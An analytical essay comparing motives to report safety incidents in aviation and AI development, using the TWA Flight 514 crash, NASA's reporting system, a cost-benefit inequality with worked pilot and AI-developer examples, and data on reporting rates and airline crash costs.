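# Shared fate and the motive to report: aviation compared with AI development

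## What shared fate means and how it enters a decision to report

Shared fate means that the person or firm that can cause or report a failure also suffers its consequences. Airline pilots are the usual example, because if the aircraft hits a mountain, they die with the passengers. A faulty AI system, by contrast, rarely hurts the staff of its developer (the firm that builds and sells or deploys it). Aviation workers report their own mistakes in unusually large numbers, and a common explanation is that pilots report hazards because they are exposed to them too. If so, no reporting form or database can give AI developers the same motive. The accident that led to America's national aviation reporting system fits this explanation poorly, because everyone in the cockpit shared the passengers' fate and the warning still did not get through.

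### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. Controllers cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 miles out and gave no altitude restriction. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, a height that was safe only much closer to the runway. The aircraft struck a ridge west of the airport, and all 92 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently.

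Six weeks earlier another crew had made the same mistake in the same place. According to the NTSB report (republished 2022), they descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon, missed the high ground and landed. They realized their mistake only when they went over the chart afterwards. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United.

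The crew told United. The NTSB found that a United representative then contacted the Dulles tower of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control. Accounts of the accident often suggest instead that the warning stayed inside the company, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) comes close to that version. The representative came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance at about 30 miles, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. United asked several other pilots to read the chart, and they read it correctly. The airline concluded that it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent a notice only to its own crews, reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

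Both TWA itself and the US Air Force had told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase, but FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and listed the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for years as a contributing cause. Linda Connell, who directed the national reporting system until 2018, says more bluntly in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA told United it didn't know what to do with the information.

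Some people with a stake in safety did report. The October crew reported after nearly dying, and TWA, which stood to lose an aircraft and its passengers' trust, had complained to the regulator. The failure lay in how the warnings were passed on and how they were received. But witnesses also told the NTSB that people withheld reports of unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and they asked for a system that would give pilots and controllers immunity. The one crew whose report the investigators could trace worked for an airline that had promised, nine months before, to accept anonymous reports and punish nobody for them. One case cannot settle much, but this one suggests that being aboard the aircraft is not enough to make people report.

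### Four levels of shared fate

A pilot's stake in a safe approach has several parts, and other people may have some of them without the rest.

In its plainest sense, shared fate means that the person who operates a system dies or is injured when it fails. Joslin uses the term this way in *Remote control* to distinguish a pilot on board from one who flies the same passengers from a ground station. Shared fate can also involve a person's career. Someone can lose a licence, a job or a good reputation over a failure even if, like an air traffic controller, they were nowhere near it. A firm shares the fate of its product when a failure costs it money through a wrecked aircraft, lawsuits or lost customers, though how much airlines lose this way is an empirical question. Firms across an industry share a fate when one firm's failure hurts its rivals, because the public grows wary of the whole industry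 or the regulator tightens the rules for everyone.

The stake at any of these levels can be expressed as the share of harm borne, which is the fraction of a failure's total expected harm that falls on the person or firm deciding whether to report. A pilot who dies in a crash with 149 others bears 1/150 of the loss of life. A developer that would end up paying $10 million of a $100 million harm bears 10%.

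Firms in an industry do share a fate, but this has little effect on any one firm's decision to report. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, argue that an individual AI developer has reason to keep its incidents private because disclosing them hurts its own reputation, and more reason when it can't trust competitors to disclose theirs. They call this a collective action problem. Every firm might be better off if all of them disclosed, but each does better still by keeping quiet while the others disclose, so reporting can be rare even in an industry with a great deal of shared fate.

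### Preventing a failure and reporting one

The motive to prevent is the reason to avoid a failure while building or operating the system. The motive to report is the reason to tell others about a failure or near miss after it has happened. If the popular explanation is wrong, I expect its mistake is to assume that anyone with a strong motive to prevent also has a strong motive to report.

About half an hour before Flight 514 crashed, the pilot of another airliner received a similar clearance at Dulles. He was a long way out and nobody had given him an altitude, so he asked the controller for the minimum. He then accepted a radar-guided approach and landed. He acted on the motive to prevent, which protected his own flight, but the clearance remained just as ambiguous for the next crew.

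A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, widens the gap. A crew can report one only after surviving it. The report can still protect them from a repeat, but a crew that has just frightened itself is presumably the least likely to make that mistake again, so most of the benefit goes to people on other flights.

Near misses also provide most of the information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that they occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who directed the national reporting system from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots often can't help explain an accident because they tend to die in it. Crews survive incidents, and he found them willing to share the experience when they were assured of protection,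 a condition that deserves as much attention as their willingness.

Joslin's evidence for the effect of shared fate concerns only prevention. He describes remote pilots as detached from the safety of their aircraft, quoting a few transcripts from military accidents, and refers to studies in which remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively when a moving ground station let them feel the aircraft's motion. If the findings hold, they give some reason to think that physical risk, or even the sensation of it, makes people more careful. They do not show whether a careful pilot will later report a mistake.

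Having a career at stake can make people more careful but less willing to report. After a crash, everyone knows that something went wrong, and the pilot's record suffers whether he talks or not. But often only the crew knows about a near miss, and then reporting it is what puts their careers at risk. An employer who punishes errors harshly to give staff a stake in safety may get more careful staff who hide whatever errors they can.

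### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of the Flight 514 inquiry, addresses the fear of punishment. The FAA opened its own scheme in spring 1975, but pilots distrusted an agency that could discipline them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no enforcement power over them, to take over. NASA has run ASRS since 15 April 1976 as a voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent system, and has received over 2.3 million reports. Anyone can file. NASA's analysts remove whatever could identify the reporter, return the identifying strip as a dated receipt, and pass the hazard on to those who can correct it. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may not use a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source,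 it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, the person had no violation in the previous five years, and the person can prove they filed within ten days.

Reynard distinguishes two protections in this design. "Use immunity" keeps the report itself from being used in enforcement, and "transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty in exchange for filing. He thought use immunity was essential, but that a successful system could conceivably start without transactional immunity.

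According to the AOPA article, the FAA's own reporting programme received no reports in its first six months, but pilots did report once NASA took over. They faced the same dangers in 1975 as in 1976, so their physical stake in safety cannot explain the change. However, the article was written decades later, and the recipient of the reports was not the only thing that changed. In the article, Connell describes an FAA deputy administrator who insisted on strong immunity incentives. The comparison cannot separate the effect of those incentives from the effect of the new recipient.

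### The decision as an inequality

Someone who has seen a failure will report it if the report is worth more to them than it costs them:

d·s·H + a·d·(1−s)·H + I > c + S + R

H is the total harm of an accident, measured in money, and d is how much the report lowers the accident's probability, so the report averts an expected harm of dH. The reporter bears a share s of that harm, and other people bear the remaining 1−s. The reporter gives harm to others a weight a, which is zero for someone indifferent to strangers and one for someone who counts a stranger's loss the same as their own. I is the private benefit of filing, such as immunity from a penalty.

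On the other side, c is the effort of filing. S is the expected harm from disclosure, meaning the chance of discipline, a lawsuit or disgrace multiplied by the harm it would do. R is the revenue that the reporter expects to lose if somebody fixes the failure. R is zero for an airline pilot but may be large for a firm with an engagement-driven product, one whose revenue or internal targets rise with how long and how often people use it.

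The term d depends on the recipient as much as on the reporter. A report averts harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it and does, and for the warnings about the Dulles clearance, d was close to zero. Reynard wrote that most reporters would stop filing if they saw no results, and ASRS sends each reporter an acknowledgement and a safety bulletin. A railway scheme on the same model, also under NASA, has fared much worse. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined it, and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

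How much I contributes is somewhat disputed. The FAA notes, on a page about the limits of ASRS data, that people who have broken a rule may be inclined to file a report to minimise their culpability, though it describes this as increasingly the exception.

The AOPA article calls it a myth that people file most reports for the immunity, because about 42% of reports have nothing to do with an infraction. The article gives no source for this figure, and a majority of reports would still involve an infraction. Even so, reporters who have broken no rule cannot be motivated by immunity from a penalty.

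Reporters seldom have just one of these reasons. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, recalls filing with ASRS after he misheard a garbled radio call and clipped controlled airspace. He mentions that NASA had no stake in assigning blame and that his identity was protected (both of which lower S), and that he had limited immunity (I). He adds that people disclose voluntarily only when they believe the knowledge will make things safer, "including for themselves", which is the s term.

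The design of ASRS addresses several terms in the inequality, but not s. Confidentiality and use immunity reduce S, the waiver of penalties raises I, postage-free and online forms reduce c, and feedback is meant to persuade reporters that d is worth something. ASRS did not change s because pilots already rode in their aircraft before it began in 1976.

Raising s by a small amount raises the left side by d·H·(1−a) times that amount. So s should have little effect when a report is unlikely to change anything, and less effect the more the reporter cares about other people. If a equals one, s has no effect, because the reporter would be as willing to report from the ground as from on board.

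### A pilot, an engineer and a firm

Putting numbers on the pilot's case requires a dollar value for the reporter's life. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the value is $14.2 million. This is the current US government figure, for a base year of 2025, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). All other inputs below are illustrative.

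Suppose an aircraft carries 150 people, including the pilot. Counting only lives, H is $2.13 billion for a crash that kills everyone aboard. If a report lowers the chance of one such crash by 1 in 100,000, and the pilot is aboard every flight it protects, then s is 1/150 and the own-life term is $142. The other 149 lives contribute 149 × a × $142, which equals the own-life term when a is 1/149, or about 0.67%. A pilot who gives a stranger's life about 0.67% of the weight he gives his own therefore has as much reason to report for the passengers' sake as for his own. Neither d nor the dollar value of a life affects this result, because both cancel.

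No pilot is aboard every flight that a report protects. The Dulles clearance could have endangered a crew from any airline. If the reporter flies one in a thousand of the flights at risk, the term for the reporter's own life drops to 14 cents, and a weight of less than 0.001% on other people's lives is enough to match it. The fraction may be far higher for a hazard at the pilot's home airport, but even at one flight in ten the term is only about $14.

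Now let a be 1%. The other lives then add about $213 to the value of filing, so if filing takes an hour that the pilot values at $100, he files. If he had no concern for others, he would weigh 14 cents against $100 and would not file.

Before ASRS, the pilot also had to consider the risk of suspension. If a report brings a 2% chance of a suspension that would cost $50,000 in pay, S is $1,000 and the pilot stays silent. Even a pilot who was aboard every protected flight would stay silent, because his two terms add up to only $354. Under ASRS, the same risk can give the pilot a strong reason to file. If the FAA has a 2% chance of discovering the violation anyway, and a prompt report cancels the suspension, then I is $1,000.

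These totals are not very reliable, since even the frightened pilot would report if d were ten times larger. The proportions are more reliable. A pilot may well value his own life above the government average, but he would have to value it at 1,500 times that average to raise the 14 cents to $213.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds that a system already on the market gives some users dangerous advice. H is $100 million, and her report would lower the probability of that harm by one percentage point. She is not a user, so her bodily stake is zero. If the firm would bear 10% of the harm and she owns one hundred-thousandth of the firm, her share is 0.0001%, worth $1. With a at 1%, as for the pilot, the harm to others adds about $10,000. Reporting would take $500 of effort, carry a 5% chance of losing a job worth $400,000 to her, and lose her a $50 share of the revenue the firm would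 forgo. These expected losses total $20,550, about twice what she would gain by reporting, so she stays silent.

A change in s alone could lead her to report, but she would have to bear a little over 1% of the harm, or more than $1 million of her own money. A change through S could also be enough, if a reporting channel cut her risk of dismissal from 5% to 2%. On these numbers, protecting her is a much easier way to change her decision, though protection would not be enough by itself if a or d were smaller.

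A firm can bear a much larger share. If H is still $100 million, and disclosure and the repair that follows lower the probability of harm by 20 percentage points, expected harm falls by $20 million. A firm that bears 10% of the harm and gives no weight to the rest counts only $2 million of that as a benefit. If the write-up costs $100,000 and the expected cost of lawsuits and bad press is $1 million, the firm discloses. But if the repair would also end $5 million in income from the behaviour at fault, the total cost rises to $6.1 million and the firm keeps quiet. It would have to bear just over 30% of the harm for the benefit of disclosure to exceed that cost.

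| | Pilot under ASRS, no violation | AI engineer | AI firm, R = 0 | AI firm, R > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $2.13 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| d | 0.001% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| s | 0.00067% | 0.0001% | 10% | 10% |
| a | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Own stake, d·s·H | $0.14 | $1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Others' stake, a·d·(1−s)·H | $213 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
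| c | $100 | $500 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| S | 0 | $20,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| R | 0 | $50 | 0 | $5 million |
| Outcome | reports | silent | reports | silent |

The third column overstates a firm's incentive to disclose, because a firm can often repair a fault without telling anyone. In that case, d should include only the further reduction in risk that comes from outsiders knowing. If a silent repair achieves 18 of the 20 percentage points, the announcement adds two, which are worth $200,000 to the firm against $1.1 million in costs, so the firm repairs the fault and says nothing. United was in a similar position in October 1974. A notice to its own crews protected its own aircraft, and the remaining benefit of disclosure was mostly to other airlines' passengers. A firm may bear almost none of the harm from a rival's product even when it bears a large share of the harm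 from its own.

### The hypothesis

If shared fate explains aviation's candour, a higher s should produce more reporting when the other terms are equal. Evidence could contradict this prediction.

The qualification about other terms will be the main difficulty. ASRS takes reports from pilots and cabin crew, and also from mechanics, dispatchers and controllers who stay on the ground. Comparing these groups would not isolate the effect of shared fate, because their occupations differ in more than physical risk. Controllers, for instance, have a separate safety programme with its own terms, and the FAA warns in its notes on the data that motivation to report can differ considerably between segments of aviation. Comparisons with AI are harder still. Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model will transfer, for reasons that have little to do with who gets hurt: competition discourages AI developers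 from sharing information, and the industry has almost none of the unions that help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

A rival hypothesis is that aviation's candour comes mainly from a low S and a positive I. If so, reporting should rise when reporters gain protection, even though nobody's share of the harm has changed, and ground staff should report freely once they have the same protection as pilots. If s is the main cause, protection should make little difference to how much pilots report, and ground staff should still report comparatively little.

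## Reporting by pilots on board and by aviation workers who stay on the ground

ASRS receives reports from people on board aircraft and from workers on the ground, so its data provide a test of whether shared fate motivates reporting. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports. Air carrier and air taxi pilots filed 4,695, general aviation pilots (who mostly fly small aircraft outside the airlines) filed 1,418, and flight attendants filed 1,302. Controllers filed 266, mechanics 260, and dispatchers, who plan airline flights and monitor them from an office, 233. The other 672 came from a category labelled "Military/Other". Pilots and cabin crew sent 84% of the reports, and the ground occupations that NASA lists sent under 9%.

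On their face these totals favour shared fate. But they also depend on how many people do each job.

### Reports per worker

Recent Bureau of Labor Statistics counts show about 150,000 airline and commercial pilots, 130,000 flight attendants and 140,000 aircraft mechanics. The FAA employs about 14,000 controllers, including trainees. It also counts roughly 650,000 active pilots who don't hold the licence an airline captain needs, many of them students. None of these groups matches NASA's categories exactly, so the rates below are approximate.

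| Occupation | Works on board | Reports, February 2026 | Approximate workforce | Reports per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air carrier and air taxi pilots | yes | 4,695 | 150,000 | 31 |
| Controllers | no | 266 | 14,000 | 19 |
| Flight attendants | yes | 1,302 | 130,000 | 10 |
| General aviation pilots | yes | 1,418 | 650,000 | 2.2 |
| Mechanics | no | 260 | 140,000 | 1.9 |

Dispatchers are missing from the table because the Bureau doesn't count them separately. Their reporting rate would match the airline pilots' if there were about 7,400 of them. The largest US airlines employ only a few hundred each, so there are probably fewer than that, and dispatchers may well report more per head than pilots.

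Aviation workers don't need to be on board to report frequently. Controllers, who can't die in a crash as those on board can, file about twice as many reports per person as flight attendants. The two rates would be equal only if there were about 26,500 controllers, and even counts that include towers outside the FAA come to fewer than 25,000.

The gap between pilots and flight attendants is just as much of a problem for the hypothesis. Pilots file about three times as often, though both groups fly in the same aircraft and would bear the same share of the harm in a crash. Shared fate may raise both rates, but it can't explain the difference.

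General aviation pilots run the greatest physical risk in the table. General aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, many times the airlines' rate, and the pilot is often alone in the aircraft. These pilots file far fewer reports per person than airline pilots, largely because they fly far less. Even per hour flown, airline and air taxi pilots seem to file about twice as often as general aviation pilots, based on rough annual averages of each group's hours. February is a slow month for private flying, which may account for much of that gap. Still, the more dangerous flying does not seem to produce more reports.

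One reason may be that a single report does little for the person who files it. NASA issued 36 safety alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received. Reports also contribute to research and a widely read newsletter, but a pilot can hardly expect any one report to make his own next flight safer.

Mechanics fit the hypothesis best, because they stay on the ground and file reports at about one-seventeenth of the airline pilots' rate. Aircraft designers, such as Boeing's engineers, are even further removed from the flight and have no category of their own in NASA's count.

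### Other differences between the occupations

The number of reports depends on both how many reportable events people see and how willing they are to report them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs reporting for charter operators under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which an employer, its staff and the FAA agree on how to treat people who report. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) records 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, with the monthly number falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review attributes the fall to better weather, training and compliance, but acknowledges that people may also have become less willing to take part, and the totals alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

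The same doubt applies to the table. An airline pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude on a busy route may know it within seconds, but a mechanic who leaves a fastener loose may never find out and so can't report it.

Immunity also matters more to some occupations than to others. Altitude deviations were the most common event in ACSF's figures, at 16%, and deviations from altitude, course or speed together made up a quarter. Controllers can see these mistakes on radar, so the pilot knows that someone else may already have a record of the violation and that a prompt report to NASA could save him from a suspension. Each of the two pilots needs his own proof of filing, so one mistake can add two reports to the pilots' total.

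Flight attendants seldom face FAA enforcement. Mechanics can lose their certificates, but their errors leave no radar trace. Dispatchers also hold certificates, and US rules make them jointly responsible with the captain for planning the flight. They also learn quickly when something goes wrong. Their apparently high reporting rate would be expected if enforcement and knowledge of events mattered more than physical danger.

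Controllers are a special case because the FAA regulates them and also employs most of them. In 2008 the FAA and the controllers' union began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which takes confidential reports and protects controllers from discipline for most honest mistakes. It received tens of thousands of reports in its first few years.

Controllers would need to file about 440 reports a month across all schemes to match the airline pilots' rate in the table, and they already send 266 to NASA. The two schemes' totals can't simply be added, because the same event can be reported to both, and airline pilots have their own ASAPs, which may receive reports that NASA doesn't. Even so, controllers quite possibly report about as often as pilots, and the ASRS figures alone understate their willingness to report.

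The start of ATSAP also allows a weak before-and-after comparison. Recorded operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose by about half between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, while the programme was spreading across the country. The FAA attributed the rise largely to more open reporting. However, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that errors also rose at centres where software had long detected them automatically, so part of the increase was probably real. If the rest came from ATSAP, protection made controllers more willing to report errors even though they were not on the aircraft themselves.

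### Pilots who fly from the ground

A remote pilot does much the same job as a pilot on board but without the physical risk, so comparing them should be more useful than comparing pilots with mechanics. Joslin is particularly worried about two arrangements in which someone who can't be hurt decides how much risk the passengers run. In one, an airliner carries a single pilot, and a second pilot on the ground takes over in an emergency. In the other, an air taxi carries passengers while its only pilot sits in a control station.

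He thinks the remote pilot will accept too much risk, and he proposes "virtual shared fate" as a correction. The control station could reproduce the aircraft's vibration, its engine noise and even the smell of smoke. None of this would change how much of the harm the pilot would bear in a crash, since the pilot would still be on the ground. If it works, it must be because it makes the pilot feel at risk or gives the pilot more information about what the aircraft is doing.

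Joslin writes that numerous studies have examined motion cueing, but he names none. Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues describe an experiment that roughly fits his description in *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*. Volunteers sat in a cabin on the end of an industrial robot arm and steered a small four-rotor drone using the view from its camera. They had to fly to a target about 3.5 metres away and hover for three seconds inside a box 3 centimetres wide.

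The researchers recruited 16 novices, but four couldn't do the task. The other 12 each flew 54 trials, half with the real drone and half with a simulated one. In a third of the trials, the cabin tilted with the drone, but at three times the angle. In another third, the cabin pushed the volunteer towards the target, and in the rest it didn't move.

Volunteers in the tilting cabin moved the control stick less than volunteers in the still one, by 13% with the real drone and 22% in simulation. They did not finish sooner. With the simulated drone, volunteers were fastest when the cabin stayed still, averaging 45 seconds compared with 60 when it tilted.

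The volunteers may have handled the drone more gently because they felt exposed to danger, or because the tilt told them which way it was leaning. The researchers designed the experiment to improve awareness of the aircraft, not to study attitudes to risk. The results from the other moving cabin favour the second explanation. When it pushed people towards the target, they moved the stick only about 2% less with the real drone, and there was almost no difference in simulation. If being moved were enough to make people cautious, that motion should have had more effect.

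*Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) covers a similar hovering task with a simulated vehicle. The researchers varied the strength of the motion and measured performance and stick activity. Neither experiment measured whether anyone would report a mistake.

Other researchers are less sure than Joslin that shared fate affects even how pilots fly. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs lists the effect of shared fate on remote pilots' decisions among the field's unanswered questions. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a 2026 review of research on drone pilots, cites a suggestion by Wheatcroft and colleagues that pilots who don't share the aircraft's fate may manoeuvre more aggressively.

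The experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues does little to support this. They asked professional pilots, private pilots, video gamers and a control group to make decisions at different levels of danger. According to the review, the professionals and the gamers produced similar results, and both were more confident than the other participants. Yet the gamers had presumably learned their habits in games, where a crash couldn't hurt them. Nobody in the experiment was in real danger, however, so it can't show how the professionals would have behaved in the air.

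Ley and Carnaroli (2026), two former US transport officials, add in the trade-press article *Mind Over Drone* that a remote pilot may also react too slowly because the threat doesn't feel immediate. That is plausible, but if the absence of shared fate can make people both too aggressive and too passive, almost any bad flying will seem to confirm its influence.

Remote pilots crash more often. Hobbs gives a US Army accident rate of 49.3 per 100,000 flying hours for remotely piloted aircraft, against 4.4 for crewed ones. He attributes part of the gap between remote and conventional aviation to uncertified components, a lack of backup systems and poorly designed controls. Remote pilots also can't hear or feel the aircraft, and a satellite link can delay its response by a second or more. One pilot apparently didn't know that his aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. The people in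 Joslin's transcripts may make offhand remarks because they don't care what happens to the aircraft, or because they can't tell what it is doing.

Risk is also different when nobody is on board. Hobbs points out that the best option for a remote pilot facing an engine failure may be to crash the aircraft deliberately on empty ground. A pilot who readily gives up an empty aircraft may be protecting people below, and his choice is weak evidence of how he would treat passengers.

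### What remote pilots report

The army told Hobbs's source that its accident rate for remotely piloted aircraft may be too low because of significant underreporting. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that people report less when they are not aboard. But it concerns accidents, not near misses, and includes no estimate of underreporting for crewed aircraft. A damaged drone may also cost less than a damaged helicopter and be easier to leave out of the records.

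There is some evidence that pilots will talk about errors and hazardous events even when they were never in physical danger themselves. Hobbs and two colleagues asked remote pilots in focus groups to recall a hazardous event or an error. One described shutting down the engine by mistake while lowering the landing gear, because the two controls were next to each other. Another described a flight whose emergency instructions had gone out of date. If the aircraft had lost its radio link, it would have flown into terrain, and the crew found the mistake only when they handed over to the next team. People who volunteer for a focus group are probably more open than most, and these pilots presumably had little to fear from the researchers.

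NASA opened ASRS to civilian drone operators in 2021 on the same terms as other aviation workers, according to Commercial UAV News' *How Commercial Drone Operations Benefit from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA also gave drone operators their own form and newsletter.

Few drone operators have responded. Ley and Carnaroli count nearly 700 drone-related reports as of 2025, or about 18 a month. Pilots of crewed aircraft also file drone reports (*Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*, Business Jet Traveler), so drone operators did not write all of these. Hooey's *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems* gives the number of remote pilot certificates in October 2024 as 415,635. That works out to about 0.04 reports a month for every 1,000 certificate holders, roughly 1/700 of the airline pilots' rate.

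Shared fate can't explain most of that difference, because mechanics, who are not on board either, file more than 40 times as many reports per person as drone operators. Many people with a remote pilot certificate rarely fly, and a small drone usually can't do nearly as much harm as an airliner, so each report prevents less harm. The FAA is also less likely to notice a drone that strays into the wrong airspace, so immunity is less valuable to its operator.

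The drone figures also count against the simplest form of the rival hypothesis, that protection alone leads people to report. Drone operators have had confidentiality and a waiver of penalties since 2021, but very few file reports. Protection removes one reason not to report, but people still need to know the scheme exists and think a report is worth the trouble.

### People on board who stay silent

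If being on board were enough to make crew members report problems, they would at least speak up when something worried them during a flight. They have the most to gain then, because a warning protects the flight they are on.

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about past situations in which they could have raised a safety concern. Everyone on the aircraft faced the same physical danger, but silence varied with rank. Pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and first officers stayed silent most often, and captains least often. Reasons for staying silent included operational pressure, fear of damaging relationships and fear of punishment.

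The survey suggests that in ordinary, uncertain situations, the social consequences of speaking up can outweigh a real but small personal risk. It relied on memory, and people may have kept quiet mostly when they thought the danger was slight, so it does not show that a first officer would stay silent about an imminent crash to avoid an argument.

Some pilots also conceal health problems that could endanger a flight. American pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and a diagnosis can ground them for months or permanently. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots in the United States. About 56% said they had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a medical questionnaire for the same reason. The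 respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent pilots in general, but clearly more than a few pilots do these things.

An untreated illness can incapacitate a pilot in flight and kill him along with the passengers, but pilots have a financial incentive to hide it. Using the government's value of a statistical life, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $142 to the pilot, whereas being grounded for several months can cost an airline pilot tens of thousands of dollars. In 2024, a committee that advised the FAA on pilots' mental health recommended that the agency create a non-punitive way to disclose conditions and treatment.

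Pilots' concealment of illness may be the most informative comparison in aviation, because pilots also file the most ASRS reports. They can usually protect their licence by reporting an altitude deviation, but reporting an illness puts it at risk. Illness is also more private than a flying error, and some pilots may not believe that they are unwell, so licensing need not explain the whole difference. Shared fate explains none of it, because pilots are on board in both cases. Physical danger does not deter a pilot who wants to die, and Joslin makes an exception for the Germanwings crash, in which a pilot killed himself and everyone else aboard.

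Between 2006 and 2008, pilots' Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) at several US airlines, including Delta, Comair and American, ended after managements and unions failed to agree on terms, chiefly those on discipline. The pilots kept flying and had the same physical stake in safety as before, but they no longer had the programmes' protection.

The programmes' own numbers can't show how many fewer hazards those pilots then reported, because a closed programme receives no reports however willing pilots are to file them. Pilots could still report to NASA, but NASA never reveals a reporter's company, so the public ASRS data can't show whether these pilots did so more or less often. They also kept some protection, since the FAA's waiver under ASRS remained and they mainly lost the airline's agreement about how it would treat them. The lapses therefore can't be used to measure how much protection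 adds to reporting, but they do show that a shared interest in staying alive was not enough to keep a reporting programme open when pilots and managers disagreed about who could be punished.

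## What a crash costs an airline or an aircraft maker

The managers who let those reporting programmes lapse were not aboard most of their airlines' flights, so the fate they shared with the passengers was mainly financial. Some crashes have helped to destroy airlines, but in the best-known study of American crashes, the average loss to shareholders was roughly the value that economists would put on one passenger's life. That finding casts doubt on the common assumption that any crash costs an airline so much in lost passengers and lawsuits that the company has every reason to look for hazards and to hear about them early.

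### Reading a loss from share prices

Economists usually estimate the loss with an event study, which subtracts the effect of market movements from the change in a firm's share price. Suppose an airline's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. The day after a crash, the market falls 1% and the airline's shares fall 3%. The market explains 1.2 percentage points of that fall, and the other 1.8 are the "abnormal return". If the shares were worth $500 million the day before, investors have lowered their valuation of the company by about $9 million because of the crash.

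That figure is a forecast of what the company will lose after insurance, including higher premiums and the profit on passengers who won't come back, and investors can be badly wrong. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, cite an estimate by Kaplanski and Levy that the stock market as a whole loses more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster whose actual cost is at most $1 billion. Prices start to recover within two days. Researchers can measure over a longer period to let the panic fade, but their figure then also reflects news unrelated to the crash.

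### The average airline

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) covers nearly all fatal US airline accidents between 1960 and 1985. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, which include the aircraft and the damages owed to victims' families, but they can't insure against passengers switching to other airlines. If customers discipline unsafe airlines, the effect should appear mainly in lost bookings, so Borenstein and Zimmerman compared demand after each crash with the demand they would have expected without it.

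They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before 1978, while the government still controlled fares and routes, and found only weak signs of an effect afterwards. The fall in the airlines' share value was statistically significant but small compared with the total social cost of the accident.

Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average loss in share value at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. These numbers are hard to reconcile. An airline saves little on fuel or crew when it flies with more empty seats, so most of the lost revenue should come out of profit. Perhaps investors underestimated the loss, but the evidence for any fall in demand was weak, so the $40 million may be too high.

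The airline's share of the harm is $4.5 million divided by the total harm, which depends mostly on the value given to the lives lost. *How Much For A Life?*, an article that discusses airliner safety equipment of the 1980s, uses a benchmark of $3 million to $5 million per life. This roughly agrees with today's official US value of $14.2 million, which is a little under $5 million in 1985 dollars. By that benchmark, a crash that killed 100 people would have done $300 million to $500 million of harm, and the airline would have borne 0.9% to 1.5% of it.

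The airline's share would still be small if any of several inputs were wrong. If the true loss in stock value were three times as large, the share would be under 5%. If all $40 million of lost revenue came out of profit, it would be 8% to 13%. Using a much lower official value from 1980, $530,000 per life, would put it at about 8%, but few economists would now defend so low a figure.

The airline bears around 1% of the harm from a crash, which is close to the share of a pilot who dies with 149 others. But the airline has that stake in every flight it operates, not just the ones that pilot flies.

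In Savage's model in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, an airline that looks only at its own safety-related costs keeps adding training, maintenance and equipment until the next dollar of prevention saves just a dollar of its own expected crash costs. An airline that bears 1% of the harm would therefore stop long before the spending ceased to be worthwhile for society as a whole. Passengers could correct this by paying more to fly with safer airlines, but crashes are too rare to show which airlines are safer. Airlines also have reasons to be careful that this calculation leaves out, including safety regulation and managers who don't want to kill anyone.

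Insurance weakens the link further. Moses and Savage note that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record rather than the individual carrier's. An airline's premiums therefore rise only a little after its own crash, and they also rise somewhat when other airlines crash.

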